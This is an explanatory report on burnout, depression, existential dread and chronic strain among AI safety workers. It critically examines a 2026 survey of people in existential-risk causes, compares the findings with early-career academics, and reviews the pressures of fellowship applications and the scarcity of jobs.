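# Psychological wellbeing and burnout among AI safety researchers, and how organisations and communities respond

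## Who works on AI safety, and what burnout, depression and dread mean

AI safety is research, policy and organising work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Many people who do this work believe AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A good number of them have described being unable to stop thinking about work in the evening and feeling guilty when they rest, and some fear that AI will kill everyone they know. Employers, funders and community groups have begun to respond with therapy, peer support and changes to working conditions.

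The evidence about this strain is thin and comes mostly from small groups of volunteers describing themselves. The word they use most readily, "burnout", covers conditions that need quite different help. An overworked engineer, a depressed one and one who expects the world to end by 2030 might all tick "burnout" on a form.

### The workforce

The best-known safety researchers work at the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments employ others, at bodies like the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities. Non-profits do independent testing, research and advocacy, and university groups do research alongside their teaching. Other people in the field have no permanent job. Some are independent researchers living on grants, and others are on fellowships, which are fixed-term and usually funded placements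 for training or research, often only a few months long. Much of the field's money and many of its staff come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources.

Nobody has published a proper census of the field. The usually cited estimate, from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, is about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, compared with 400 in total in 2022. McAleese listed 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety.

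That method misses many people, including anyone who works on safety at an organisation that does not call itself a safety organisation. An academic who commented on the count thought this gap outweighed any overcounting. The method also misses most independents and fellows, though fellowship programmes expect to take more than two thousand people in 2026. The list has 50 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute, which itself reports more than 100. The company figures for technical staff also look low (40 at Anthropic, 15 at OpenAI), although the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, also thought that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. In other places the list overcounts. Apart Research appears twice in the technical list, and a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence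 in Cambridge replied that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on relevant questions.

The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (2026), considers 1,100 a likely undercount and guesses at "a few thousand people". The larger number is probably more useful for questions about wellbeing, since a headcount of organisations tends to miss people without secure contracts. Even a few thousand is small; 80,000 Hours points out that a single conservation charity, the Nature Conservancy, employs 3,000 to 4,000. Someone who thinks so few people are working to prevent a catastrophe may find it hard to take time off.

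### What people in the field believe

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed people due to attend. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people answered 70% or higher. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AGI would exist by 2033.

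Attendees differ from typical staff because they are senior and were chosen by invitation, and most have built a career on the premise that the risk is high. Critics complained that the guest list favoured one intellectual circle, but the circles they thought under-represented include some of the field's deepest pessimists, so it is hard to say which way this skews the results. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment. One respondent put extinction below 10% and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. The distinction matters a good deal to someone lying awake worrying, because disempowerment need not involve everyone dying.

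Estimates from outside the field are lower. 80,000 Hours cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or a comparable disaster. It also cites a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3% and practised forecasters put it at 0.38%. Both exercises predate much of the recent progress in AI. Whether or not they are right, many people in AI safety live with an estimate far higher than the risk of death that most workers associate with their jobs.

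### Burnout and its neighbours

The World Health Organization (WHO) classifies burnout as an "occupational phenomenon", not a medical condition, in ICD-11, the current edition of its International Classification of Diseases. The WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) attributes burnout to chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed and lists three dimensions: exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness at work. The WHO advises against using the term for areas of life outside work.

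The three dimensions go back to the psychologist Christina Maslach, who interviewed care and social workers in the 1970s. Nadon, De Beer and Morin (2022), in *Should Burnout Be Conceptualized as a Mental Disorder?*, describe the order in which Maslach and colleagues expect them to appear. Stress at work first uses up a person's energy. The exhausted person then pulls away from the work to protect what energy is left, and finally notices that this withdrawal is spoiling the work and loses confidence in it. Imagine a policy analyst who used to enjoy briefing ministers. The analyst now puts off opening the inbox, has begun to call the briefings theatre and suspects, correctly, that they have got worse. Two weeks away from work bring real relief. (This analyst and the other people in the examples below are invented.)

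Major depressive disorder is a diagnosis, and its symptoms extend beyond work. DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two-week period, one of which must be low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. The others include disturbed sleep, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness, poor concentration and thoughts of death. A researcher with depression might take the same two weeks off as the analyst but wake at four every morning and get no pleasure from friends or music.

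Generalised anxiety disorder involves excessive worry about several parts of life that is hard to control and occurs on most days for at least six months. It comes with symptoms such as restlessness, muscle tension, irritability or poor sleep. A grants officer with the disorder might worry about AI on Monday, the rent on Tuesday and a mole on Wednesday, and good news about the mole would bring only brief relief.

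Existential dread, by contrast, is persistent fear or hopelessness specifically about the death of oneself, one's family or humanity. A programme manager with this dread might work well and be good company, but have stopped paying into a pension and cry after a daughter's birthday party because there may not be many more. No diagnostic manual lists existential dread as a disorder, though it can develop into one. The DSM's word "excessive" is hard to apply here, because a clinician needs some view of how likely the feared event is to judge whether the fear is out of proportion.

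Many people fit none of these descriptions but have what might be called chronic strain. They have lasting stress or guilt, or are persistently unable to rest, but they still function and have no diagnosable disorder. An engineer with chronic strain might meet every deadline, answer messages at midnight and spend a two-hour Sunday walk working out what else they could have achieved in that time.

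Moral injury is lasting distress from taking part in, or failing to prevent, something one believes is wrong. Clinicians first wrote about it in soldiers. In an AI company, it might affect a tester who approved a model against their own judgement because the launch date was fixed, and who still lies awake over the decision a year later. A colleague who argued against the launch and lost, but without lasting distress, has a disagreement with their employer rather than a psychological injury, even if the disagreement is serious and the colleague is right.

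People can have several of these conditions at once, and specialists dispute the line between burnout and depression. Bianchi, Swingler and Schonfeld (2024), in *Burnout*, argue that the two are hard to tell apart, and they worry that people given the milder-sounding label will miss potentially life-saving treatment for depression. They would rather study job-related anxiety and depressive symptoms directly. Nadon and colleagues agree that the research is too muddled to make burnout a separate diagnosis, but think it would be just as premature to discard it as an occupational syndrome. Even if they are right, the risk of missing depression remains. In a field where people talk freely about being burned out, it would be a mistake not to ask those who say so about their mood outside work.

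### Why the rates differ so much

Most burnout research uses the Maslach Burnout Inventory. Its general version has 16 statements, which people rate by how often each applies to them, from 0 (never) to 6 (every day). Researchers average the answers separately for exhaustion, cynicism and professional efficacy. They then need a rule for deciding from the three averages whether someone is burned out. *Health care worker burnout after the first wave*, a Japanese study from the COVID-19 pandemic, counted someone as burned out if exhaustion was above 3.5 and either cynicism was above 3.5 or efficacy was below 2.5. An average of 3.5 lies between "a few times a month" and "once a week".

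Such cutoffs are conventions. In *Identification of Surgeon Burnout via a Single-Item Measure*, the thresholds for a longer version of the inventory select the worst-scoring third of a reference sample of doctors and nurses, so about a third of that sample had "high" exhaustion by definition, however exhausted they actually were. Bianchi and colleagues note that the inventory's authors concede in their manual that no clinical research has tied any particular score to serious trouble.

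Depression and anxiety have better-established questionnaires. On the PHQ-9, people rate how often in the past two weeks they have had each of nine symptoms of depression, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Totals run from 0 to 27, and clinicians commonly treat 10 or more as a reason to look further. The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way, with seven questions, a maximum of 21 and the same common cut-off of 10. Neither score is a diagnosis, which requires a clinical assessment. A badly overworked person with no low mood can score 9 on the PHQ-9 from poor sleep, tiredness and trouble concentrating. Researchers have built several scales for moral injury, mostly for soldiers and health workers. Chronic strain and dread about AI have no standard questionnaire with an accepted cut-off, so surveys tend to measure them with single questions.

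A single question can measure burnout reasonably well. In one common version, people rate their burnout by their own definition, choosing from five answers that range from "I enjoy my work. I have no symptoms of burnout" to feeling completely burned out. In *Can a single question effectively screen for burnout*, a study of Australian cancer care workers, 28% placed themselves in one of the three burned-out categories and 32% scored high on the inventory's exhaustion scale. The two measures correlated at 0.68, so they often but not always identified the same people.

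The trouble starts when the question is about having experienced burnout, with no period and no severity attached. Answers from emergency-medicine trainees in *A 2-Question Summative Score Correlates with the Maslach Burnout Inventory* show how much that matters. They rated how often the statement "I feel burned out from my work" applied to them:

| Way of counting | Share of trainees |
|---|---|
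| Ever | 94.7% |
| At least once a week | 37.0% |
| Every day | 6.2% |

All three figures come from the same trainees answering the same question. Burnout looks nearly universal among them if it means ever having felt burned out, but fairly rare if it means feeling burned out every day.

Burnout rates also vary with the scoring rule. *Physician burnout in the Eastern Mediterranean region* pools dozens of estimates and gets 24.5% where researchers required bad scores on all three dimensions, 35.6% where they required any one and 41.6% where they required any two. In a single group of doctors, the last figure could not be higher than the second, since everyone with two bad scores also has one. But these two figures come from different studies and have very wide margins of error.

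Even the burnout rate for the general public depends on how burnout is measured. *Burnout subtypes in the German working population* reports a rate of 4 to 7% among working people. *When work interferes with life* cites an American study that used a two-question measure and found burnout in 27.8% of a general comparison sample and 37.9% of physicians. Because both groups answered the same questions, the ten-point gap between them is more informative about medicine than either number alone. The 59% who reported burnout in a 2026 survey of people working on existential risk and similar causes cannot sensibly be compared with the German 4 to 7%, because the two surveys measured burnout differently.

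### How a job exhausts people

The job demands–resources model is the most widely used account of why jobs burn people out. Demands are the parts of a job that take sustained effort, such as workload, deadlines or distressing material. Resources are the parts that help a person meet those demands or make the effort feel worthwhile. Nadon and colleagues list autonomy, feedback, social support and chances to grow as resources, and recognition has a similar effect.

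A tester might have nine days to check a new AI model for dangerous abilities before its release. The days are long, and the next model arrives before the tester has recovered, so ordinary tiredness becomes chronic exhaustion. Cynicism develops separately, from a lack of resources. The tester has no say over the deadline, cannot discuss the confidential findings with friends and never hears what the company did with them. After a while the effort seems pointless and the tester stops caring much about the result. In the last step of the burnout model, burnout harms mental and physical health.

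Now suppose the tester can move the deadline by a few days, works alongside a trusted colleague and hears that one of the findings changed the release. The workload is much the same, but the model predicts less harm because control, support and recognition protect people from some of the effects of the demands. If an employer shortens the hours but still ignores the findings, staff will probably be rested but still not care about the work.

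Nadon and colleagues group the known risks at work under six headings: too much work, too little control, too little reward or recognition, isolation, unfair treatment, and a clash between a person's values and those of the workplace. The last is especially relevant to safety staff who think their company is moving too fast.

Nadon and colleagues report that meta-analyses largely support the model. Bianchi and colleagues are more cautious. They conclude that stress at work predicts burnout, but only weakly, which they think may explain why programmes aimed solely at the workplace have had limited success. The two views are largely compatible, because a cause can have a consistent effect across thousands of workers and still explain little about why one person burns out and another does not.

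Temperament may explain some of the rest. People who are prone to negative emotion report more burnout, and Nadon and colleagues mention tentative evidence that personality matters more than working conditions. A field that attracts people partly because they take remote dangers seriously might therefore have higher rates of burnout even with ordinary workloads. Managers also didn't create the belief that there is a 25% chance of catastrophe, and they can't remove it. That belief can make every hour off hard to justify and a finished project feel like no progress, which adds to the demands of an otherwise decent job and drains its resources.

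## The 2026 survey of people working on existential risk and similar causes

The 59% figure for burnout comes from a survey that Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org, ran to prepare for an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. 80,000 Hours recorded the interview in June 2026 and released it in late July. The host, Luisa Rodriguez, had also spoken to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. Greenberg's team does not seem to have published the questionnaire, the data or a separate write-up. Even so, the survey is the closest thing the field has to a measurement of distress among the people working in it.

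### Who answered and what they reported

The team surveyed people working on causes that effective altruists consider important and neglected. Some worked on existential risks such as AI, and others on animal welfare or on building the EA community. Most were between about 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. The number of people answering each question ranged from 60 to 110, because some questions were optional and some respondents dropped out partway. The EA Forum post *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (80000_Hours, 2026) puts the total at about 80.

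The survey has no published breakdown by cause, so nobody outside the team can tell how many of the 80 worked on AI safety. The 59% could include both a campaigner who watches slaughterhouse footage all day and an engineer who tests language models.

Respondents ticked the items they faced on a list of psychological challenges, and the median respondent ticked six. The right-hand column below shows the range that sampling error alone would allow if exactly 80 people had answered each question.

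| Answer | Share | 95% interval with 80 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% | 58–78% |
| Impostor feelings | 60% | 49–71% |
| Burnout | 59% | 48–70% |
| Guilt | 56% | 45–67% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% | 43–65% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 22–42% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 19–39% |
| Interpersonal difficulties | 28% | 18–38% |
| Fear of death (own or others') | 22% | 13–31% |
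| Challenges at least moderately hurt effectiveness | 52% | 41–63% |
| Had considered cutting back or leaving | 45% | 34–56% |

The five most common problems would be familiar in many demanding jobs. Impostor feelings, for instance, are the belief that one is not good enough for one's position and will be found out, and people can have them whatever they think about human extinction. Fear of death has the lowest figure in the table, though an outsider might expect it near the top. But beliefs about the stakes can also contribute to the more ordinary problems. One respondent wrote that because the need is effectively unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". Someone who thinks like that could tick guilt and difficulty switching off without ticking fear of death.

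The list format probably raised the numbers. When the team asked people to describe their challenges in their own words, about 9% mentioned fear of death, compared with the 22% who ticked it. About 13% wrote about isolation or relationships, far fewer than ticked either of the matching boxes. A tick shows that a person recognises a problem, but not how bad it is or whether they would have mentioned it unprompted.

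The burnout item was especially broad. Greenberg described it as "some experience with burnout" and added that the word means different things to different people. Some of the 59% who reported it may have been recalling a single bad period. Under a similarly broad definition, almost all of the emergency-medicine trainees discussed earlier counted as burned out.

The answers about effectiveness and leaving are more useful to an employer because they concern consequences for work, but they are also imprecise. Someone who "considered cutting back or leaving" may have had a passing thought or drafted a resignation letter.

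The survey also listed problems without asking about benefits. A couple of respondents complained that the question about how hard the work had been on their mental health had no answer for people it had helped. Others said their anxiety had fallen once they started working on the thing they feared. The survey can't show whether such people were rare or a sizeable minority.

### Why few respondents seemed to have a disorder

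Greenberg reported that very few respondents appeared to have major depressive disorder or generalised anxiety disorder. Rodriguez found this odd, given how many had thought about leaving, and wondered whether the two questionnaires the team used were missing something. Greenberg replied that people can struggle a good deal without having a disorder. 80000_Hours describes the typical problem as chronic strain.

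Respondents could tick many difficulties on the survey's list and still score low on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, because the list counted any difficulty, however mild. For example, a policy researcher might tick difficulty switching off, impostor feelings, burnout, guilt, anxiety and loneliness, which makes six, the same as the median respondent. On the PHQ-9, the same researcher might report only poor sleep on more than half the days in the past fortnight (2 points), and tiredness and trouble concentrating on several days (1 point each). The total would be 4, well below the usual cut-off of 10.

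The 29% of respondents who ticked hopelessness or depression don't contradict the finding either. The survey combined the two in a single option, and a person can feel hopeless about AI policy while still enjoying time with friends.

Other explanations are less comforting. Therapy and medication were among the things most often named as helpful by respondents who had tried them. Someone whose antidepressants are working will score low on a questionnaire about recent symptoms, even if they had a severe episode last year and still need the treatment. People who were having an episode may also have skipped the survey or not finished it. The result also depends on the thresholds the team chose. The team hasn't published those thresholds, the names of the questionnaires, or the number of people who met the thresholds.

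Chronic strain still seems the most likely explanation for most respondents. But the "very few" finding is the survey's least documented, and even a low rate of depressive disorder would matter. In a workforce of 3,000, a rate of 5% would mean 150 people.

### How far off the numbers could be

If Greenberg's team had drawn 80 people at random from everyone working on these causes, and 59% had reported burnout, the 95% margin of error would be about 11 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41 ÷ 80)), for a range of 48% to 70%. The range would be 47% to 71% with 60 respondents and 50% to 68% with 110. These ranges are too wide for the exact order of impostor feelings, burnout, guilt and anxiety to mean much.

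The uncertainty is greater for AI safety alone. If half of the 80 respondents worked on it and 59% of that half reported burnout, the range would run from 44% to 74%. People who apply the headline figures to AI safety also assume that AI researchers resemble animal welfare campaigners in this respect, which nobody has checked.

These ranges assume random sampling. It is unclear how the team found its respondents, but people chose whether to take part, and that choice may well have depended on how they were feeling. If people who had burned out were twice as likely to answer as people who had not, a true rate of 42% would appear in the results as 59%. If they were half as likely to answer, perhaps because another form was too much for them, a result of 59% would mean a true rate of about 74%. Recruiting 800 people in the same way would narrow the ranges but would not remove any such bias.

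An inflated figure seems more likely, because a survey about psychological difficulty tends to attract people who have some. Research on academics offers indirect support. *Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers* (Dreisoerner, Goetz and colleagues, 2026) pooled 148 studies and four databases, covering more than 138,000 people, most of them doctoral students. Average symptom severity was about 36 on a scale from 0 to 100 in samples of whoever was easy to reach, and about 18 points lower in studies that sampled randomly or surveyed a whole group. The gap is too large to ignore, but self-selection can't explain all of it, because the two kinds of study also differed in which problems they measured.

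Leaving out people who have already quit biases the results in the other direction. One respondent to a different survey described becoming unhappy and unproductive in an EA career, staying for years because others were suffering too, and finally trying to return to an old profession, only to find they could no longer do it as well. A survey of current workers would miss this person. An employer deciding how much support to offer current staff can reasonably leave out former staff, but a student who wants to know how often this work burns people out needs to count those who burned out badly enough to quit.

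Suppose that one in five people who entered the field had since left, and that nine in ten of those had burned out. Including them would raise the rate from 59% to 65%. The real numbers could be quite different, since people also leave for better pay, for family reasons or because they have changed their minds about AI.

The survey provides the field's only prevalence figures so far, which also cover several other causes, and there is little else to check them against. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, an August 2026 post by someone who had spent the summer at an AI safety residency, reports "a fair amount of burnout" there and some isolation. The writer took the survey as a sign that this was not peculiar to one residency. The post is useful testimony, but it comes from one observer at one programme and contains no count. *Knowing too much alone*, which compares AI safety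 staff with climate scientists, reports finding no study of distress among people in AI safety and governance and asks readers to point one out. Another researcher has invited the AI safety community to fill in an anonymous questionnaire about the emotional effects of working with AI, and has promised to share the results.

### Are early-career academics any different?

Julian Hazell posted about the survey on the EA Forum in August 2026, and readers debated what its results meant. One commenter questioned whether AI safety work is unusually harmful to the people who do it. The commenter argued that early-career academics are also ambitious people in competitive jobs with long hours and weak boundaries, and cited figures gathered by an AI model suggesting that they fare about as badly. On this view, people in AI safety find it flattering to blame the exceptional importance of their work,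 but the more ordinary cause is that the field has copied a familiar kind of high-pressure workplace. If so, it could use remedies that other workplaces have already tried.

Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. They argued that academia is notorious for poor pay and for producing more PhDs than it has jobs for, while AI safety has more money and fewer of these problems. If AI safety staff are just as distressed, they reasoned, something about the work itself must also be causing distress. They added that academia has known about its mental health crisis for decades without solving it. The first commenter replied that much of AI safety's workforce also has insecure employment, an issue more directly relevant to newcomers to the field.

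Both arguments rely on the rates being comparable. The academic figures come from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021), *Doctoral researchers' mental health and PhD training satisfaction* (Naumann, Matyjek and colleagues, 2022), a 2019 survey of 6,320 PhD students, a 2020 survey of about 7,600 postdocs and a study of 302 Australian PhD students. These figures are based on quite different questions.

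| Problem | 2026 survey | Academic figure | What the academic figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off | 68% | 49% | PhD students who said their university had a long-hours culture |
| Impostor feelings | 60% | 42% | Australian PhD students with frequent impostor thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% | 17% | PhD students above a cut-off for symptoms, usually over the past two to four weeks |
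| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% | PhD students above a cut-off for symptoms over the past one to two weeks |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% | Berlin doctoral researchers who were severely or very severely lonely in lockdown |
| Considered leaving | 45% | 51% | Postdocs who had considered leaving research because of work-related mental health concerns |

The question about long hours concerns the university, not the person answering, so it doesn't show whether that person works long hours or can stop thinking about work. An AI researcher on a four-day week might still lie awake every night. The commenter also cited a figure of 78% for PhD students who rank work–life balance among their top five concerns. Even a fairly contented student has five top concerns, so the figure doesn't show how serious the problem is. Wonkhe, a British higher education site, lists work–life balance as PhD students'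 most common concern, at 37%. Using 37% instead of 78% makes academics look much better off than Greenberg's respondents rather than worse off.

Naumann and colleagues surveyed 222 doctoral researchers in January and February 2021, when Berlin had been under strict lockdown for almost two months. Three-quarters of them said their mental wellbeing had worsened during the pandemic. The 24% figure for loneliness covers those who scored 9 or more on a standard scale, which leaves out anyone who was only moderately lonely. Greenberg's 32% includes anyone who ticked a box, in a year without lockdowns, so we can't sensibly say which group is lonelier.

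The similarity between the two depression figures is probably a coincidence. Satinsky and colleagues' 24% pools 16 studies, whose individual results ranged from 10% to 47%. In the studies that used the PHQ-9, the pooled rate was 18%. They also warn that screening questionnaires identify about twice as many cases as structured clinical interviews do. Greenberg's 29% is the share of people who said yes to "hopelessness or depression", which is a self-description that includes despair about the future rather than a symptom score.

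Estimates of anxiety among early-career academics vary so widely that someone could pick a figure to suit either argument. The share above a cut-off for anxiety was 4% in the Berlin study, 17% in the pooled estimate from Satinsky and colleagues, and 30% in the later one from Dreisoerner and colleagues. In that last analysis, the choice of questionnaire accounted for about a third of the variation in prevalence between results, while respondents' demographic characteristics mattered much less. The 2026 survey and the academic studies used different kinds of question, so a gap between them in either direction reveals little about the people who answered.

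The closest match between the two surveys is the question about whether psychological difficulties had made people think about quitting. The postdoc version was narrower because it didn't include cutting back, yet 51% said yes. Postdocs therefore look slightly worse off, but they also chose whether to take part, and they answered during the pandemic, when six in ten thought it had damaged their career prospects.

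Greenberg's unpublished questionnaire scores might allow a better comparison than anything in the table. If "very few" meant 5 of 80 respondents, or 6%, and the team used a standard cut-off, depression would be much rarer among AI safety staff and their colleagues in neighbouring causes than among PhD students, for whom Satinsky and colleagues found a rate of 18% using the PHQ-9. The group would still have plenty of strain, but the lower rate of depression would be evidence against the claims that existential risk work is uniquely damaging and that the field simply reproduces academia's problems.

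Academic research shows that distress is common in a group with similar ages and ambitions. Dreisoerner and colleagues estimate that depressive symptoms are two to three times as common among early-career researchers as in the general population of the same age, and anxiety symptoms three to five times as common. Satinsky and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about PhD students and young adults, even allowing for the weaknesses of screening questionnaires. The commenter who doubted that AI safety is special therefore started from a reasonable assumption. An anxious young researcher who can't stop working would not be unusual in a biology department, so a high rate of distress among people working on AI safety isn't enough to show that AI is the cause.

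Even if academics and AI safety researchers had the same burnout rate, the causes could differ. For example, insecure contracts might explain most of the distress in academia, while guilt about the stakes might explain most of it in AI safety. Longer contracts would then help academics a lot but do little for AI safety researchers.

### What a fair comparison would need

Both groups would have to answer the same questions about the same period. The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 are the obvious choices for depression and anxiety, since they would also allow comparison with dozens of existing studies. Difficulty switching off needs a separate measure. *Examining the associations between mental health, life balance, work-method autonomy*, a study of 117 postdocs in the Boston area, measured perceived boundary control, which is how far people feel able to decide where work stops and private life begins. This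 is much closer to difficulty switching off than a question about long-hours culture is.

The comparison group matters too. A permanent employee at an AI company is more like a software engineer than like a PhD student, while a fellow on a three-month placement is more like a postdoc. Researchers would need to record age, hours, pay and length of contract, and compare people who are similar in those respects.

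They could also make comparisons within AI safety to find out whether the subject matter adds to the strain. If, among people with the same kind of contract and the same hours, those who think catastrophe is more likely report more strain, their beliefs probably contribute to it. This would not be conclusive, because anxious people may give higher estimates in the first place. Following the same people over several years would help to show whether the strain or the belief comes first.

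Greenberg's data could provide a rough version of this test. Animal welfare workers face suffering on an enormous scale, but few of them expect it to kill their families. It would be informative if the AI safety respondents had much more dread than the animal welfare respondents but a similar amount of guilt. With 40 people in each group and rates near 59%, though, only a difference of about 22 percentage points or more would be distinguishable from chance.

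A proper study would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between, say, 30% and 40%. That is a lot in a field of a few thousand, but not unrealistic. Finding them without relying on volunteers would be harder. 80,000 Hours has been collecting details of people interested in reducing risks from AI, beginning with a post titled *Fill out this census*, and researchers could invite a random sample from that list and report how many replied. However, the list includes people who are interested but don't work in the field, and it misses those who never signed up. 80,000 Hours also shares the information with safety teams and organisations, some of which may be hiring, so researchers would have to collect any answers about mental health separately and anonymously. They would also need to find people who have left, perhaps through old staff lists and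 fellowship cohorts.

Greenberg's team could start by publishing the wording of its questions, the number of AI safety respondents and the scores on the two clinical questionnaires, which would not require surveying anyone else.

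## People trying to enter the field: short contracts, rejection and isolation

Greenberg surveyed people who already worked on a cause, so the results are of little use for understanding people still trying to get in. Someone entering AI safety can easily spend more than a year on courses, applications and short placements, and most applications fail. That uncertainty may cause some of the distress that people tend to attribute to the subject matter.

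### From a first course to a job

*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026), a post announcing a new training programme, describes the usual route into research. Newcomers take an introductory course from BlueDot, learn technical skills on the ARENA programme and do a part-time remote project with a mentor through SPAR. They then apply to a full-time fellowship such as MATS, which places about 120 people at a time with established researchers. The fellowship is supposed to lead to a junior research job.

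The introductory course is the easiest step, but finishing it doesn't tell people whether they are good enough for the next one. Some are also sent back to it. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) gathered rejection letters from more than 20 organisations and found that almost half recommended BlueDot by name. It notes that someone who has already taken BlueDot's courses can end up feeling "stuck at the starting gate". Almost all the letters invited people to reapply, but many organisations send the same letter to everyone they reject, so applicants can't tell from it whether they missed a place by one rank or never had a chance.

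Applying takes a lot of unpaid time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant's log, records 22 hours on a single MATS application: 4 on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test. MATS rejected the application. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS used an AI model to screen out clearly unsuitable applicants, then scored the rest. It let the top 600 or so, just over a quarter of the 2,200 who applied, go on to apply to individual mentors. About 120 got offers.

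MATS has become much harder to get into since 2022. The first three figures below come from MATS staff, and the last follows from the numbers of applicants and offers:

| Cohort | Acceptance rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 33% | First cohort with open applications |
| Around 2024 | About 15% | Approximate figure |
| Summer 2025 | 4.3% | Everyone who completed the first stage; about 7% of those who completed every stage |
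| Summer 2026 | About 5.5% | Offers as a share of all applicants |

Other programmes are no easier to get into. Pivotal, a research fellowship, says in *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open* that it accepts about 3% of applicants and that similar programmes accept 1–5%. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the field's hiring, reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3%.

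These rates make an individual's prospects look worse than they are, because people apply to several programmes. Someone who applies to ten fellowships, with a 5% chance at each, would have about a 40% chance of at least one offer if the results were independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But they are not fully independent. Programmes look for similar things, so one applicant may get four offers while another gets ten rejections. At 22 hours each, ten applications would take five and a half working weeks, although later ones go faster because many of the questions are the same.

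About 26% of applicants to MATS for summer 2026 (569 people) had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* Not all of them had been rejected before, since about a tenth of each cohort has already been through MATS. In *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, one person recalls six months of "floundering" while applying to "fellowship after fellowship without success". A rejection is weaker evidence about ability than it probably feels at the time. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, and that reviewers facing thousands of applications can't spend long on each.

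Those who do get in have little time to prove themselves. The summer 2026 programme lasted 12 weeks and provided a $15,000 stipend, housing, meals and travel, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*. The autumn programme lasted 10 weeks. Fellows who want to stay on can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, which MATS awards based on their mentor's endorsement and a blind review of their work, according to *Applying to MATS*. In the summer programme, a fellow who spends eight weeks on a difficult idea that fails has four left to produce something reviewers can judge. One MATS mentor has complained that fellows' careers benefit most from projects with visible results, even when the mentor would like them to spend the time thinking.

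About 75% of MATS fellows continue into the extension. Some of the others may not have applied because they had found jobs or returned to a degree, so the success rate among applicants may be higher. MATS now funds the extension in full. In 2024 fellows first had to win an outside grant, so this change removed one source of uncertainty.

People who complete a training programme may still need a grant afterwards. A MATS co-director reported around 2024 that 63% of past fellows had applied for funding as independent researchers straight after the programme. Such grants typically paid for a few months of work, with no employer and no promise of renewal. Grants are also slow to expand with demand, because only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that well over half of the field's philanthropic money comes from one foundation, Coefficient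 Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which does not fund some categories of project. Researchers working in those categories have few other places to apply.

The last step is finding a job. MATS has followed up one cohort of 18 people after its extension. Five months after the extension, six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. MATS attributed the unemployment partly to there being fewer safety jobs than researchers who wanted one. Because the cohort was so small, the 17% unemployment rate has a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 39%. Only three of the 18 had reached an established organisation after two rounds of selection and most of a year's work.

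MATS's larger alumni survey, sent out in 2025, had much better results, with most respondents working at AI safety organisations. But MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer. MATS also reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 now work on AI safety. Many of them could still have insecure work, because a researcher on a third consecutive short grant could count as working in the field.

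### More seats than jobs

*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* projects, partly from data collected before 2025, that about 20 research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. Another seven programmes, in areas such as journalism, policy and entrepreneurship, should train about 300.

Nobody has counted the permanent jobs these people could move into. McAleese estimates that the workforce grew from 400 to 1,100 full-time equivalents between 2022 and 2025, or roughly 230 new posts a year. That figure excludes vacancies created when people leave, and McAleese missed many employers. Even if the real number were three times as high, there would be about three research seats for every new post.

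The comparison somewhat exaggerates the competition. Some seats are part-time and remote, and students can take them without expecting a job to follow. One person can also fill two seats in a year. But counting on a fellowship to lead directly to a permanent job is a considerable risk.

Employers, meanwhile, complain that they can't find staff. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that a shortage of experienced researchers causes both problems. Organisations have too few people to supervise juniors, so they hire only those who can work with little supervision, but fellowships mostly produce juniors. More money doesn't fix this quickly, because a funder can pay for 50 extra fellowship places in a few months but can't produce 50 experienced managers.

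In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, programme organisers report hearing from employers that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified candidates, while a vacancy for a programme manager or similar generalist may attract hundreds of applications but no more than five qualified people. Someone who can't get a research job might therefore have better prospects as a generalist, but would have to give up the career that their courses and fellowships had prepared them for.

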